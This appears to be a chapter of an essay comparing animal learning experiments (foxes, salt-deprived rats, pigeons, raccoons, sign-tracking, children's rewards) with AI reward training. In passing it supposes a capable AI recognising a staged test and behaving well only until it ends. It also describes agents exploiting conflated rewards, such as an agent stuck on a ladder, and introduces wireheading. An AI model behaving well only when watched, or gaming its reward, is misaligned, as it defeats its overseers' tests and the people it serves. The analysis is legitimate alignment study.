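The fox experiment gives good evidence that breeders can make a behaviour common if they measure it and keep selecting for it. It also gives a little evidence that the behaviour lasts outside the tests. Trut and others raised several selected foxes in laboratories or at home, and found them good-tempered and devoted. Several others escaped from the farm for days at a time, and all eventually came back. They may have returned out of attachment, but Trut thinks they probably couldn't have survived in the wild, so like the puppy they may have come for the food.

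The hens provide less evidence of this kind. Muir housed them with their own families, and in Craig and Muir's later comparison each cage held birds from a single stock. Neither arrangement tests whether the hens would be peaceful towards unfamiliar hens of another breed.

A trait that nobody tested for may be harmless until conditions change. *Are AIs Like Animals* also mentions the Irish Lumper, a potato that gave heavy crops on poor soil. Irish farmers had relied on it for decades when a new blight reached Europe in 1845. The Lumper had almost no resistance to the blight, but farmers could not have learned this from good harvests in earlier years.

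One defender of the comparison with evolution thinks AI will move into a world with many more options, as people did when they gained contraceptives and sweeteners. The foxes and hens never gained such options. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* treats dogs as a reassuring case, since many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, but doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe. Such a dog might replace humans with owners who loved it and played with it more than any human could. An ordinary dog's behaviour would not show whether it wanted what was good for its owner or just wanted an ideal owner.

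Christiano's careful breeders would try to address this by retesting at each new level of ability, so that no step went far beyond what they had already seen. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* similarly suggests pausing often to check an AI model's alignment as its abilities grow. This works as long as the breeders survive each failure and can recognise it. They can discard a fox that bites, but they may not get a second attempt with an animal that can overpower them. They could instead stage a safe imitation of that situation. A fox doesn't know that a hand in its cage is a test, but a sufficiently capable AI might recognise the imitation and behave well only until it ended.

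## Rats that suddenly want salt

Breeding changed the foxes' motives over decades, but an animal's motives can also change overnight, because what it finds rewarding depends on the state of its body. Rats with enough sodium dislike very salty water but seek it out when they run short. Experimenters can therefore train an animal, change what it finds rewarding by changing the state of its body, and see whether its learned goals change too.

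### Twelve rats and a lever

For *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge fitted twelve female rats with tubes that delivered liquid directly into their mouths. From time to time, a metal lever came out of the cage wall with a sound, and the rat then got a squirt of salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats got the squirts whatever they did to the levers.

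The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected them with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic the brain's signals of severe salt loss, a state these laboratory rats had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid, so the rats could not learn by tasting it that they would now enjoy the salt.

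The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared after the injections, and within a few seconds they were sniffing, grasping and gnawing it. They pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change and they went on ignoring the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more excitable. More than 80 per cent of them also made the licking movements rats make in response to pleasant tastes, before any salt had reached their mouths.

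When the squirts resumed later that day, the salt produced 40 times as many of these movements as it ever had before, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive. Five days later, when the rats had recovered their salt balance, the lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test.

The prediction-error rule that the puppy followed cannot produce this result. Suppose the salt lever has a value of −10 after training. The injection doesn't change that value, because the rat learns nothing about the lever from it. When the lever appears and no salt follows, the error is 0 − (−10) = 10, and a step size of 0.5 moves the value to −5, then to −2.5, and on towards zero. Under this rule, the rats' aversion should have faded over many trials without turning into attraction. Treating salt loss as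 a new situation with its own value estimate doesn't help, because the rats had no good experience of the lever in any state.

Twelve rats is a small sample, but other experiments have given similar results. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that drank a sour or bitter liquid when they were short of salt, because experimenters had once mixed that flavour with salt. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (Stouffer and White, 2005), rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. When both compartments were dry, salt-deprived rats preferred the salt side and normal rats preferred the water side. When the experimenters switched which rats were short of salt, the preferences switched too.

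Salt loss also turns salt's reward value from negative to positive. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salt normally pushes the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but after salt loss it produces peaks in that activity larger than those for sugar. The rats with the lever therefore had a learned desire that matched their new reward before they had received it.

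### Rats that had to taste first

Other rats have failed what looks like an easier test. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues at Cambridge trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected the lever and the chain so that neither delivered anything. Sugar water should now have been worth more than dry pellets, but the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. Dickinson calls this *incentive learning*, meaning that an animal has to find out how good something is in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

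Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, tested whether the same was true when rats became less thirsty. They gave 32 rats a flavoured drink on three days, when half the rats were thirsty and half were not. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Half of each group drank as much water as they liked before the final half-hour test, in which pressing the lever earned nothing.

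| Tried the drink before training while | Tested while | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Rats that were no longer thirsty pressed less for the drink only if they had tried it before when they weren't thirsty. Without that experience, they pressed at least as much as the thirsty rats. Each group had eight rats, and the only reliable difference was between the group that pressed less (the last row) and the other three.

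The rats in the last row might have pressed less because the whole cage had become less exciting. To rule this out, Lopez and colleagues trained 24 rats on a lever and a chain that earned different drinks. Each rat had tried one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they worked less at the action that had earned the drink they had tried while not thirsty. They must have combined what they knew about the drink with what they knew about how to get it.

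The effect also occurs with motivations other than thirst. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found it with hunger and food pellets. Lopez and colleagues describe rats that had learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot place. The rats kept avoiding it in the cold until the experimenters had exposed them to its warmth there.

Balleine's rats pressed a lever, then walked to the food dish and pushed open a flap, and he noticed that a change in hunger affected the two actions differently. Rats that had learned while hungry pressed the lever often when they were full, but they did not open the flap. Rats that had learned while full pressed slowly when hungry but opened the flap often. So the same rat could act on an outdated value of the food at the lever and on its current appetite at the dish. The smell of food behind the flap might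 have explained this, but a more systematic study in 1995 confirmed that prior tasting matters more for actions further removed from the food.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

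### Devaluation and habit

Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to test whether an animal is acting to get a particular result. They train the animal to earn a food, then make the food worthless to it in a different place, for instance by making it ill after it eats the food. Then they test the original action without giving any food, because otherwise the animal could learn during the test that its action now leads to something nasty.

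In 1981 Christopher Adams and Dickinson found that rats pressed a lever less after experimenters had paired the food it earned with illness, so the rats had been pressing at least partly to get the food. Adams reported in 1982 that after much longer training, devaluing the food no longer reduced the pressing. The usual interpretation is that pressing had become a *habit*, which the sight of the lever triggers whether or not the rat wants the food. In terms of value estimates, with enough repetition the food's value passes back to the act of pressing and stays there after the food becomes worthless.

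A habit of this kind would be a clear case of a learned motive outliving its reward. In five experiments published in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried to show that people acquire habits in the same way. More training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of them. These experiments don't support the claim that extra practice alone turns a human goal into a habit, though people certainly seem to have habits, and a laboratory can't match years of daily repetition.

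Incentive learning also complicates the test. In a devaluation test, the owner feeds the puppy until it is full and then calls it. A puppy that still comes may want something other than biscuits, but if it has only ever had biscuits when hungry, it may not have learned that they are less enjoyable on a full stomach. Balleine and Dickinson found that rats kept pressing a lever even for food that had been paired with illness, until they tasted the food again, although another researcher found that rats pressed less without tasting it again. An animal that fails a devaluation test may be acting from habit, pursuing a different goal, or pursuing the original goal with outdated information.

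### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, tries to explain why some rats adjust immediately and others don't. He divides the brain into a *Learning Subsystem* and a *Steering Subsystem*. The first, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out knowing little and learns from experience. The second consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains circuits that the genome specifies in some detail. One circuit amounts to a rule that whatever the animal is thinking of doing is a good idea if its body is short of salt and salt is about to arrive.

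In Byrnes's model, the Steering Subsystem, which has no concept of a lever, gets its information about the future from two kinds of prediction by the Learning Subsystem. The first is a general estimate of how well things are going, much like the value estimate V. The second is a set of hundreds of narrower predictions about bodily events, such as tasting salt, feeling sick or needing to salivate. The brain trains each narrower prediction against what then happens in the body.

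In the salt experiment, the sequence would be as follows:

1. During training, the lever comes to set off a prediction of salt.
2. The Steering Subsystem combines that prediction with the body's normal salt level and responds with aversion.
3. After the injections, the lever sets off exactly the same prediction.
4. The Steering Subsystem now detects a shortage of salt, so it responds to the prediction with approval, and the rat approaches.

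The learned part of the brain doesn't need to change at all between the second step and the fourth.

Byrnes suggests that the thirsty rats failed because the bodily predictions fade very quickly with delay and distraction, whereas the general value estimate covers rewards much further in the future. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came the instant it retracted, but a rat pressing for sugar water still had to walk to the dish and open the flap. On this account, only the general estimate was active at the lever, and it had learned nothing about sugar water and thirst. By the time the rat reached the flap, the prediction of drinking was strong enough for the innate circuit to respond. The account also fits Dickinson's walk to the watermelon stall.

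In one of Dickinson's own experiments, with Nicholas in 1983, rats that were short of salt immediately pressed a lever more, even though they had to walk to the drink afterwards. They weren't pressing to get salt, so the result isn't the counterexample it appears to be. In Byrnes's simplified description, the cage had one door to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, the lever opened the salt door, and the water door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest it was the other way round. When the experimenters sealed the doors and induced salt hunger, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Byrnes thinks that being in the cage triggered a weak prediction of salt, and that the resulting approval applied to whatever the rat thought of doing, which was often to press the lever.

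Byrnes acknowledges that salt and thirst might involve different circuits, though he believes the thirst result also holds for salt. He also notes that the rats with the salt lever may have been slightly short of salt at some point and tasted a little in their feed, and their value estimates might have generalised from that. This is not his main guess, but he thinks it is worth checking. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified, because some bodily predictions in people seem to reach further ahead than the watermelon story implies. For example, once Dickinson had gagged on watermelon, the thought of it could presumably make him feel sick even when he was far from any.

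### Recalculating the value of a remembered taste

Dayan and Berridge offer a rival account in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014). They distinguish *model-free* learning, which stores only how good or bad a cue has been, from *model-based* learning, which stores what the cue leads to. A rat with only a stored value would know that the lever was bad but not that it meant salt. They argue that the lever reminded the rat of the taste of salt, and that the rat's brain recalculated what that taste was worth in its new state.

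Robinson and Berridge use an equation from Zhang and colleagues to describe the change:

Ṽ(s) = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

The reward the rat remembers is r, and κ represents its bodily state. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and log κ is zero, so the lever keeps its old value. In an invented example that omits the last term, r is −2. If salt loss raises κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and the lever's value becomes 3. Adding 5 to the value of every cue would also have made the third lever attractive, but the rats ignored it. The equation therefore works only if something restricts the change to cues for salt, which is why Dayan and Berridge think the rat must have remembered what each lever predicted.

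*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* offers a different explanation for why salt changes from bad to good. Its simulated rats have an ideal salt level and are rewarded for getting closer to it. Suppose the ideal is 10 and a drink adds 2. A rat at 10 moves away from the ideal and loses reward, while a rat at 4 moves closer and gains some. This explains the response to the taste of salt in either state, but a rat still needs some way to connect the lever with salt in advance.

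Byrnes's account is closer to Dayan and Berridge's than their different terms suggest. Both require a learned prediction specifically about salt and an evaluation of salt that the rat did not learn from experience. Byrnes objects mainly to the term "model-based", because it covers both a learned understanding of the world and a fixed rule in the hypothalamus, which he considers about as different as two things in a brain can be.

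Dayan and Berridge differ more from Byrnes over habits. They suggest that long training may blur an animal's idea of what it is working for, from one particular food to something tasty in general. Making the animal dislike that food would then leave its motivation largely intact, even though it was still acting to get a result. Byrnes thinks habits and plans both consist of thoughts in the same learned model, and that in a habit the thought of the action has become attractive enough without the thought of its result.

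Dickinson and Balleine, in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, had already proposed two processes, one by which bodily needs directly affect an animal's response to cues, and another by which they affect its deliberate actions only after it has tasted the result while in that state of need. This describes the pattern well. Byrnes tries to explain it with his suggestion about delay, which one could test by waiting several seconds between the salt lever and the squirt. If he is right, rats trained this way should be much less attracted to the lever when they become short of salt.

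### Redirection and lag

The salt experiment is good evidence that an innate circuit can redirect a learned want without retraining. The rats' past experience had taught them the opposite, yet they changed at the first opportunity. The experiment is weaker evidence that such circuits cope with novelty, because salt loss was new to these rats but not to their ancestors, who would have died if they had ignored it. Rats that lack a vitamin, by contrast, sample unfamiliar foods until one happens to make them feel better, and only then come to prefer it.

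The redirection was also crude, since gnawing a metal lever gave the rats no salt. (Other animals approach cues even when doing so makes them lose food.) And rats do not always overcome a bad experience with salt so easily. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014), rats had only strongly salted water to drink for a day. Five weeks later they still avoided mildly salted water, which rats normally prefer to plain water. An injection of angiotensin II, a hormone that provokes thirst and can provoke salt appetite, did not overcome the aversion. These rats were not short of salt, however, so the result doesn't contradict the lever experiment.

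The thirst and hunger experiments show just as clearly that learned wants can lag behind a changed reward, but this lag is weaker evidence of drift than it might seem. Even a rat that cared only about reward would have to guess how rewarding sugar water was when thirsty if it had only drunk it when hungry. Three half-hour sessions with the drink were enough for the rats in Lopez and colleagues' experiment to learn its value. Their behaviour fits a learner that pursues its reward using outdated information about as well as it fits one whose goals no longer match its reward. The overtrained rats that kept working for food that had made them ill are a better example of drift, though Dayan and Berridge's blurred idea of food could also explain their behaviour.

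An earlier post by Byrnes, which he has since marked as deprecated, brought the salt rats into discussions of AI in 2020. He described the genome as having successfully given rats the goal of eating salt when they need it. A critic objected that selection had rewarded only fitness, which rats have no concept of. Both were right, because the critic was using the selection comparison, while Byrnes was comparing the genome to a programmer who writes the rules that steer a learning system. The salt rats count as a success for the designer only in Byrnes's comparison.

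### Whether AI training has anything like this

The procedure that scored a language model in training normally isn't used once people are using the model. If the developers later change their minds about what deserves a high score, the model behaves the same way until they retrain it. The model is like a rat at the lever that hasn't yet tasted the drink while in its new state, except that the model has no equivalent of the flap, where an innate circuit can change the rat's behavior.

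Developers can give a model new instructions without retraining it, and its behaviour often changes immediately. But the model learned to follow instructions in training, so this ability can fail in the same ways as anything else it learned. The rats, by contrast, never had to learn that salt is good for an animal that lacks it. Developers also put filters around models to block dangerous answers, but unlike an appetite, a filter doesn't give the model any reason to prefer a different answer.

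A closer match is a system that writes several answers and uses a separate scoring model to pick the best. Replacing the scoring model immediately changes which answer is chosen, without changing the system that wrote the answers. But the scoring model is usually another trained network, with learned errors of its own.

Engineers could imitate the rat's arrangement more directly by having a system predict several quantities separately and letting fixed code decide how much each is worth:

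V = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + …

Each ψ is a learned prediction, such as how much salt is coming, and each w is a weight that the code sets according to present needs. If the predicted amount of salt is one unit, changing the weight on salt from −10 to 10 changes the value of the lever from −10 to 10 without any new learning. A system that had stored only the total could not recalculate it. Reinforcement-learning researchers have built similar systems using successor features, but developers don't usually train language models this way.

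Byrnes studies these circuits, including those he thinks lie behind human social drives, because he thinks programmers may one day have to write something similar for an AI that learns as a brain does. Salt is a favourable case for such a rule because the rat's tongue tests the prediction of salt every time the rat tastes something. The innate circuit can therefore rely on the prediction without having any information about how another part of the brain makes it. A programmer who wanted a rule about deceiving people would need an equally dependable detector of deception to train the prediction, and nobody has one.

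## When cues, tokens and payments change what is wanted

The salt-starved rats neither gained nor lost anything by gnawing the lever. Pigeons, however, will peck at a signal for food even when every peck cancels the food. This differs from the failures people usually fear from AI, because the pigeons go wrong during training, when the reward is still there to correct them.

### Pigeons that peck their food away

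In 1968 Brown and Jenkins found that pigeons start pecking a lit key even when pecking does not earn them food. They lit the key, a small disc on the wall, and then delivered grain to a feeder below it whatever the bird did. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the lit key at some point in 160 trials, and most began between trials 20 and 40.

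The following year, Williams and Williams changed one rule so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. A bird that never pecked would be fed every time. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that most of the birds pecked less than before but kept pecking, and lost a good deal of food. Only one bird collected more than 90 per cent of the grain.

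In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz tested whether pigeons pecked because they found it rewarding to turn off the light. He left the light on after a peck, and they still pecked on 50 to 66 per cent of trials. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared a red key that cancelled food when pecked with a white key that had no effect on it. The cancellation affected the birds' behaviour, but they kept pecking. When Williams and Williams lit a harmless key beside one that cancelled food, their pigeons mostly pecked the harmless key. They soon switched when the experimenters swapped the keys' roles without warning.

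Lesaint and colleagues explain this with a model in which two learning systems jointly choose each action. One predicts what each action leads to and favours waiting by the feeder. The other assigns value to objects and draws the bird towards the one it values most. Food follows the light only if the bird holds back, so holding back raises the light's value and makes it harder to resist, while pecking lowers its value.

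A simplified version shows why the pecking can persist. Suppose food is worth 1 and the chance of a peck equals the light's current value. If the bird pecks on a share p of trials, food follows the light on the other 1 − p, so the light's value settles near 1 − p. Because p equals the light's value, it settles near one half, and the bird loses about half its food indefinitely. The simulated birds that relied heavily on the second system lost almost half of theirs.

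Simulated birds that relied on the first system soon stopped pecking. Real pigeons in a later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues also soon stopped, which cast doubt on the original result. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the two experiments happened to use different kinds of bird. That is plausible, but the procedures also differed, and the modellers adjusted their settings by hand to match each result.

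### Raccoons and pigs that would not part with a coin

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a similar problem with tokens. The Brelands, whose company had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, wanted a display in which a raccoon put money in a piggy bank. The raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin for food. When it also had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it back out and held it tightly for several seconds before letting go. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food, so the Brelands gave up on the display.

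Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, usually four or five for each reward. They did this quickly at first. Over weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop the coin repeatedly on the way, push it along with its snout and toss it in the air. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, too slow to earn enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

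Chickens learned to peck plastic capsules off the end of a slide. About a fifth of them started dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, and some did this with more than half the capsules they got. The habit nearly always began only when the capsules started rolling towards the birds.

The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. Pigs root for food, chickens hammer seed pods and insects, and a raccoon may rub a crayfish to remove its shell. The animals treated the token much as they would treat food. The coin had come to signal food, which set off behaviour that normally helps a raccoon eat, so the raccoon may not have wanted to own coins even though it looked like a miser.

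The Brelands chose these examples from their failures, so they don't show how often training goes wrong. Four out of five chickens did the capsule job properly. The examples do show that animals bring their own tendencies to training, and that reward can strengthen these along with the behaviour the trainer wants. A language model also starts reward training with tendencies, which come from the text it has learned to imitate. But gradient descent will normally weaken a tendency that repeatedly reduces reward. The pigs' rooting grew stronger while they went hungry, so their failure is a poor guide to what would happen to the model.

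### Rats that approach the lever and rats that approach the food

Psychologists say an animal is *sign-tracking* when it approaches a signal for reward and *goal-tracking* when it goes to the place where the reward will arrive. Some animals mostly do one, some mostly do the other, and many do both.

*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) compared two lines of rats, bred over 20 generations to be either very active or inactive in unfamiliar places. A lever appeared for eight seconds, and then food arrived in a tray elsewhere in the cage, whatever the rats did. The active line learned to approach and handle the lever, while the inactive line learned to go to the tray. Both lines learned at the same rate, so the lever seemed to predict food equally well for both.

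Flagel and colleagues then let the rats poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without food. Rats from both lines poked more than control rats for which the lever had never predicted food, so they would work for the lever itself. The effect was larger in the sign-trackers, so the two lines differed in how much they wanted the lever despite having the same training and reward.

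The sign-trackers and goal-trackers also differed in their dopamine release. The researchers measured it in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, in five rats from each line over six sessions. In the sign-trackers, release grew when the lever appeared and shrank when the food came, as expected if dopamine signals the prediction error δ. In the goal-trackers, release when the food came did not shrink, even though they had learned to expect the food. Eleven ordinary rats showed the same two patterns.

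Next, the researchers gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during seven training sessions, and tested them without it in the eighth. The active line had not learned to approach the lever, but the inactive line went to the tray as readily as rats that had never had the drug. Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine is needed for a cue to become attractive in itself, but not for learning every link between a cue and a reward.

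That conclusion may be too strong. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports that rats needed D1 dopamine receptors to learn either response, but needed D2 receptors only to learn sign-tracking. Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine in only one brain region, and they acknowledge that prediction errors might occur elsewhere in the goal-trackers' brains.

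If sign-trackers stayed attracted to the lever after losing interest in the food, that would be a clear case of a learned want separating from its reward. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* supports this, since making the food worthless reduced only goal-tracking. But *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that other researchers have contested the finding. The rats with the salt lever are also evidence against a general rule that the attraction persists when the reward's value changes, since their attraction to the lever changed as soon as their need for salt did.

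According to *When cues take the wheel*, people rarely approach and handle a cue, so researchers usually have to infer sign-tracking in humans from where people look. The older evidence that people come to want a means for its own sake is mostly about money and work.

### Mill's miser and Allport's sailor

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People want it at first for what it buys, but many come to want to possess it more than to spend it, and this desire can keep growing even as they lose interest in the things it buys. Mill thought power, fame and virtue could also become ends in themselves. He welcomed this in the case of virtue, because someone who loves virtue for its own sake benefits everyone else. A parent who praises a child for honesty may likewise hope that the child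 will one day be honest when nobody is there to give praise.

The psychologist Gordon Allport made this into a general theory in 1937. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but can become independent of them, which he called *functional autonomy*. In one of his examples, a man who first went to sea to earn a living is now a wealthy banker. He no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. Allport also described workers who feel compelled to do a careful job long after their income stopped depending on it.

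Critics can reply that other rewards may remain after the original one has gone. The sailor may miss the company, the excitement or the respect of his crew without ever having cared about the sea itself. The careful worker still gets praise, or at least avoids embarrassment, and a miser's hoard gives him security. To show that a motive is autonomous, an experimenter would have to remove every reward that might sustain it and see whether it lasted, which nobody can do with the sailor. His longing for the sea is about equally probable whether or not some hidden reward sustains it, so it is weak evidence that human wants become independent of the brain's reward signal. It does show that they can outlast the reward an observer would have named.

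### Children with felt-tip pens

If a reward makes people value whatever led to it, rewarding them for something they already enjoy should make them like it more. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1973 with 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children that if they drew, they would get a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and the rest got nothing. A week or two later, the pens were put out in the classroom again, with no award offered.

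| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Promised an award | 9% |
| Given a surprise award | 18% |
| No award | 17% |

The children in the first two groups received the same award, so the promise must have made the difference. Lepper and his colleagues thought a child who draws to get a certificate comes to see drawing as something done for certificates. This is the *overjustification* account of what psychologists now usually call the undermining effect.

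A 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments by Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan found that promised, tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting activity. The reduction was about 0.4 standard deviations when the reward was just for taking part and 0.3 when it was for doing well. Unexpected rewards had no reliable effect, and praise tended to increase interest, though less so in children.

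Deci and his colleagues were partly replying to Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who had combined 96 experiments in 1994 and found little harm from rewards in general. Deci's group objected that this analysis averaged interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people had no interest to lose. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko analyzed the two kinds separately in 2001 and found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. Tangible rewards reduced interest in interesting tasks if people got them merely for taking part, but rewards for meeting a standard could have no effect or a positive one. Both sides accept that a promised prize for doing something enjoyable can reduce later interest in it, but they disagree about how common this is outside the laboratory. Most of the experiments measured interest only once, soon after the reward.

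### When a borrowed value should fade

The prediction-error rule explains Mill's miser better than it explains the children. Money regularly comes before things that people find rewarding, so its estimated value rises, as the value of the owner's call did for the puppy. Because this estimate is a forecast of later reward, it should fall if that reward stops coming.

How fast it falls depends on what the learner does. Suppose the step size α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, and that money suddenly stops buying anything. Someone who keeps trying to spend it gets nothing each time, so the error is 0 − V and the estimate loses a tenth of its value. After seven attempts it has fallen by more than half. A miser just goes on holding his money. Each moment of holding it leads to another moment of holding it, with the same high estimate, so the error is only

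δ = 0 + 0.99V − V = −0.01V

and the estimate loses a thousandth of its value at each step. It takes about 690 steps to halve. A miser can therefore go on valuing worthless money for a very long time without having acquired a new ultimate end. He has an outdated forecast that he never tests, like the thirsty rats that had not yet tried the sugar water while thirsty.

A cue should also lose value if it is often present when no reward follows. In one of Williams and Williams's experiments, a key that was always lit attracted hardly any pecks when another key lit up only before food. Lesaint and colleagues reproduce this in their model by assuming that the permanent light loses value between feedings.

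The rule cannot explain why the children who expected a certificate later drew less. Suppose a child enjoys each drawing session by an amount worth 5, and the certificate adds another 5. The value of drawing rises from 5 towards 10 while the awards last, then falls back towards 5 when they stop. It never drops below its starting point, so the child should draw at least as much as before. Explaining the reduction requires something more, such as a change in how much the child enjoys drawing or in why she believes she does it. Gradient descent has no step in which a system draws conclusions about its own motives. The result is therefore weak evidence about what reward does to an AI, unless the AI has learned to reason about why it acts as it does.

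### Rewarding the means

A means that gets its value from a reward eventually loses that value if the reward stops following it. But if a designer builds the value of the means into the reward itself, prediction errors will not reduce it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this can do.

They let r(s) be the reward that expresses what a person wants for its own sake in each situation s. V\*(s) is the value of being there, which is the reward that will follow if the agent acts as well as possible, measured against the long-run average. A designer conflates means and ends if the agent instead gets a mixture of the two:

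r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

Rescaling r̂ or adding a constant to it makes no difference. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation.

Their example has three situations, which one can think of as staying at home, standing in a ticket queue and attending a concert. On each day at home, there is a small chance ε that the agent can join a queue. Queuing costs 1 a day. From the queue the agent can go on to the concert, which is worth M, and it is then back at home. It can also choose to stay in the queue. Taking ε = 0.01 and M = 100, and setting the value of being at home to zero, their formulas give these figures:

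| | True reward r | Value V\* | Reward with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queue | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Concert | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

An agent that does what the person wants spends about 100 days at home, one in the queue and one at the concert. It earns a true reward of 99 points in 102 days, an average of 0.97 a day. Under the mixed reward, it earns (3.9 + 99.95)/102, or about 1.02 a day. An agent that never leaves the queue earns 3.9 a day under the mixed reward, so an agent that maximises the mixed reward will stay there for good. Its true reward will be −1 a day, the worst average possible in this world.

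The mixed reward for the concert is still about 25 times that for the queue. But the agent can queue every day and attend the concert only about once in 102 days. With these numbers, any β above roughly 0.02 produces the failure. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the degree of conflation, the same failure occurs if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Conflation can easily arise when developers learn a reward from human choices. A person shown two short clips of behaviour will tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the standard method assumes that they are comparing only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where each clip is a single step from the same starting point, this method learns V\* itself, up to a constant. For example, a person might prefer joining the queue to staying at home, and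 the method would then assign a higher reward to queuing itself.

Something like this happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward learned from human feedback. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If its reward includes credit for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, it might earn more by repeating that exercise forever than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave.

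They acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-situation example and that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition of conflation. They expect trouble where the desired outcome is rare and some step towards it is easy to repeat but unrewarding in itself. Many tasks aren't like that, and rewarding such a step can even help, as a small penalty for thirst did in the simulated grid.

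The agent in the queue maximises its reward signal perfectly, but the signal departs from what the designer intended. Mill's miser has the opposite problem, if he has one, because he pursues coins that his brain's innate rewards need not favour. The arithmetic would apply to him too if his estimate of what money is worth had become an end in itself. An AI trained on a flawless reward could fail in the same way if it came to pursue its own value estimates, though Marklund and colleagues do not study that possibility.

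Designers can reward progress safely if they take the reward back when the progress is undone. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that rewarding an agent for the change in some measure of progress doesn't alter its preferences among ways of behaving. If V\* is the measure in the queue example, joining the queue earns 97.1 and staying in it earns nothing more. Going on to the concert earns another 1.9, and returning home loses 99.0, so the bonuses cancel out over the whole cycle. This works when designers add the bonuses themselves and know which parts of the reward are bonuses. If they have learned the reward from people's choices, they would first have to find out which parts of it people want for their own sake.

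## Electrical brain stimulation, drugs and the refusal of easy pleasure

An animal trained with food has to eat to get its reward, but an electrode in the right part of the brain can produce the reward without food, and so can some drugs. Experimenters can use them to test whether an animal or person trained by reward will give up everything else once the reward is available directly. AI researchers call this *wireheading*, after the wire in the animal's head, and use the same word for a machine that takes control of its own reward signal.

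### Rats that pressed for current

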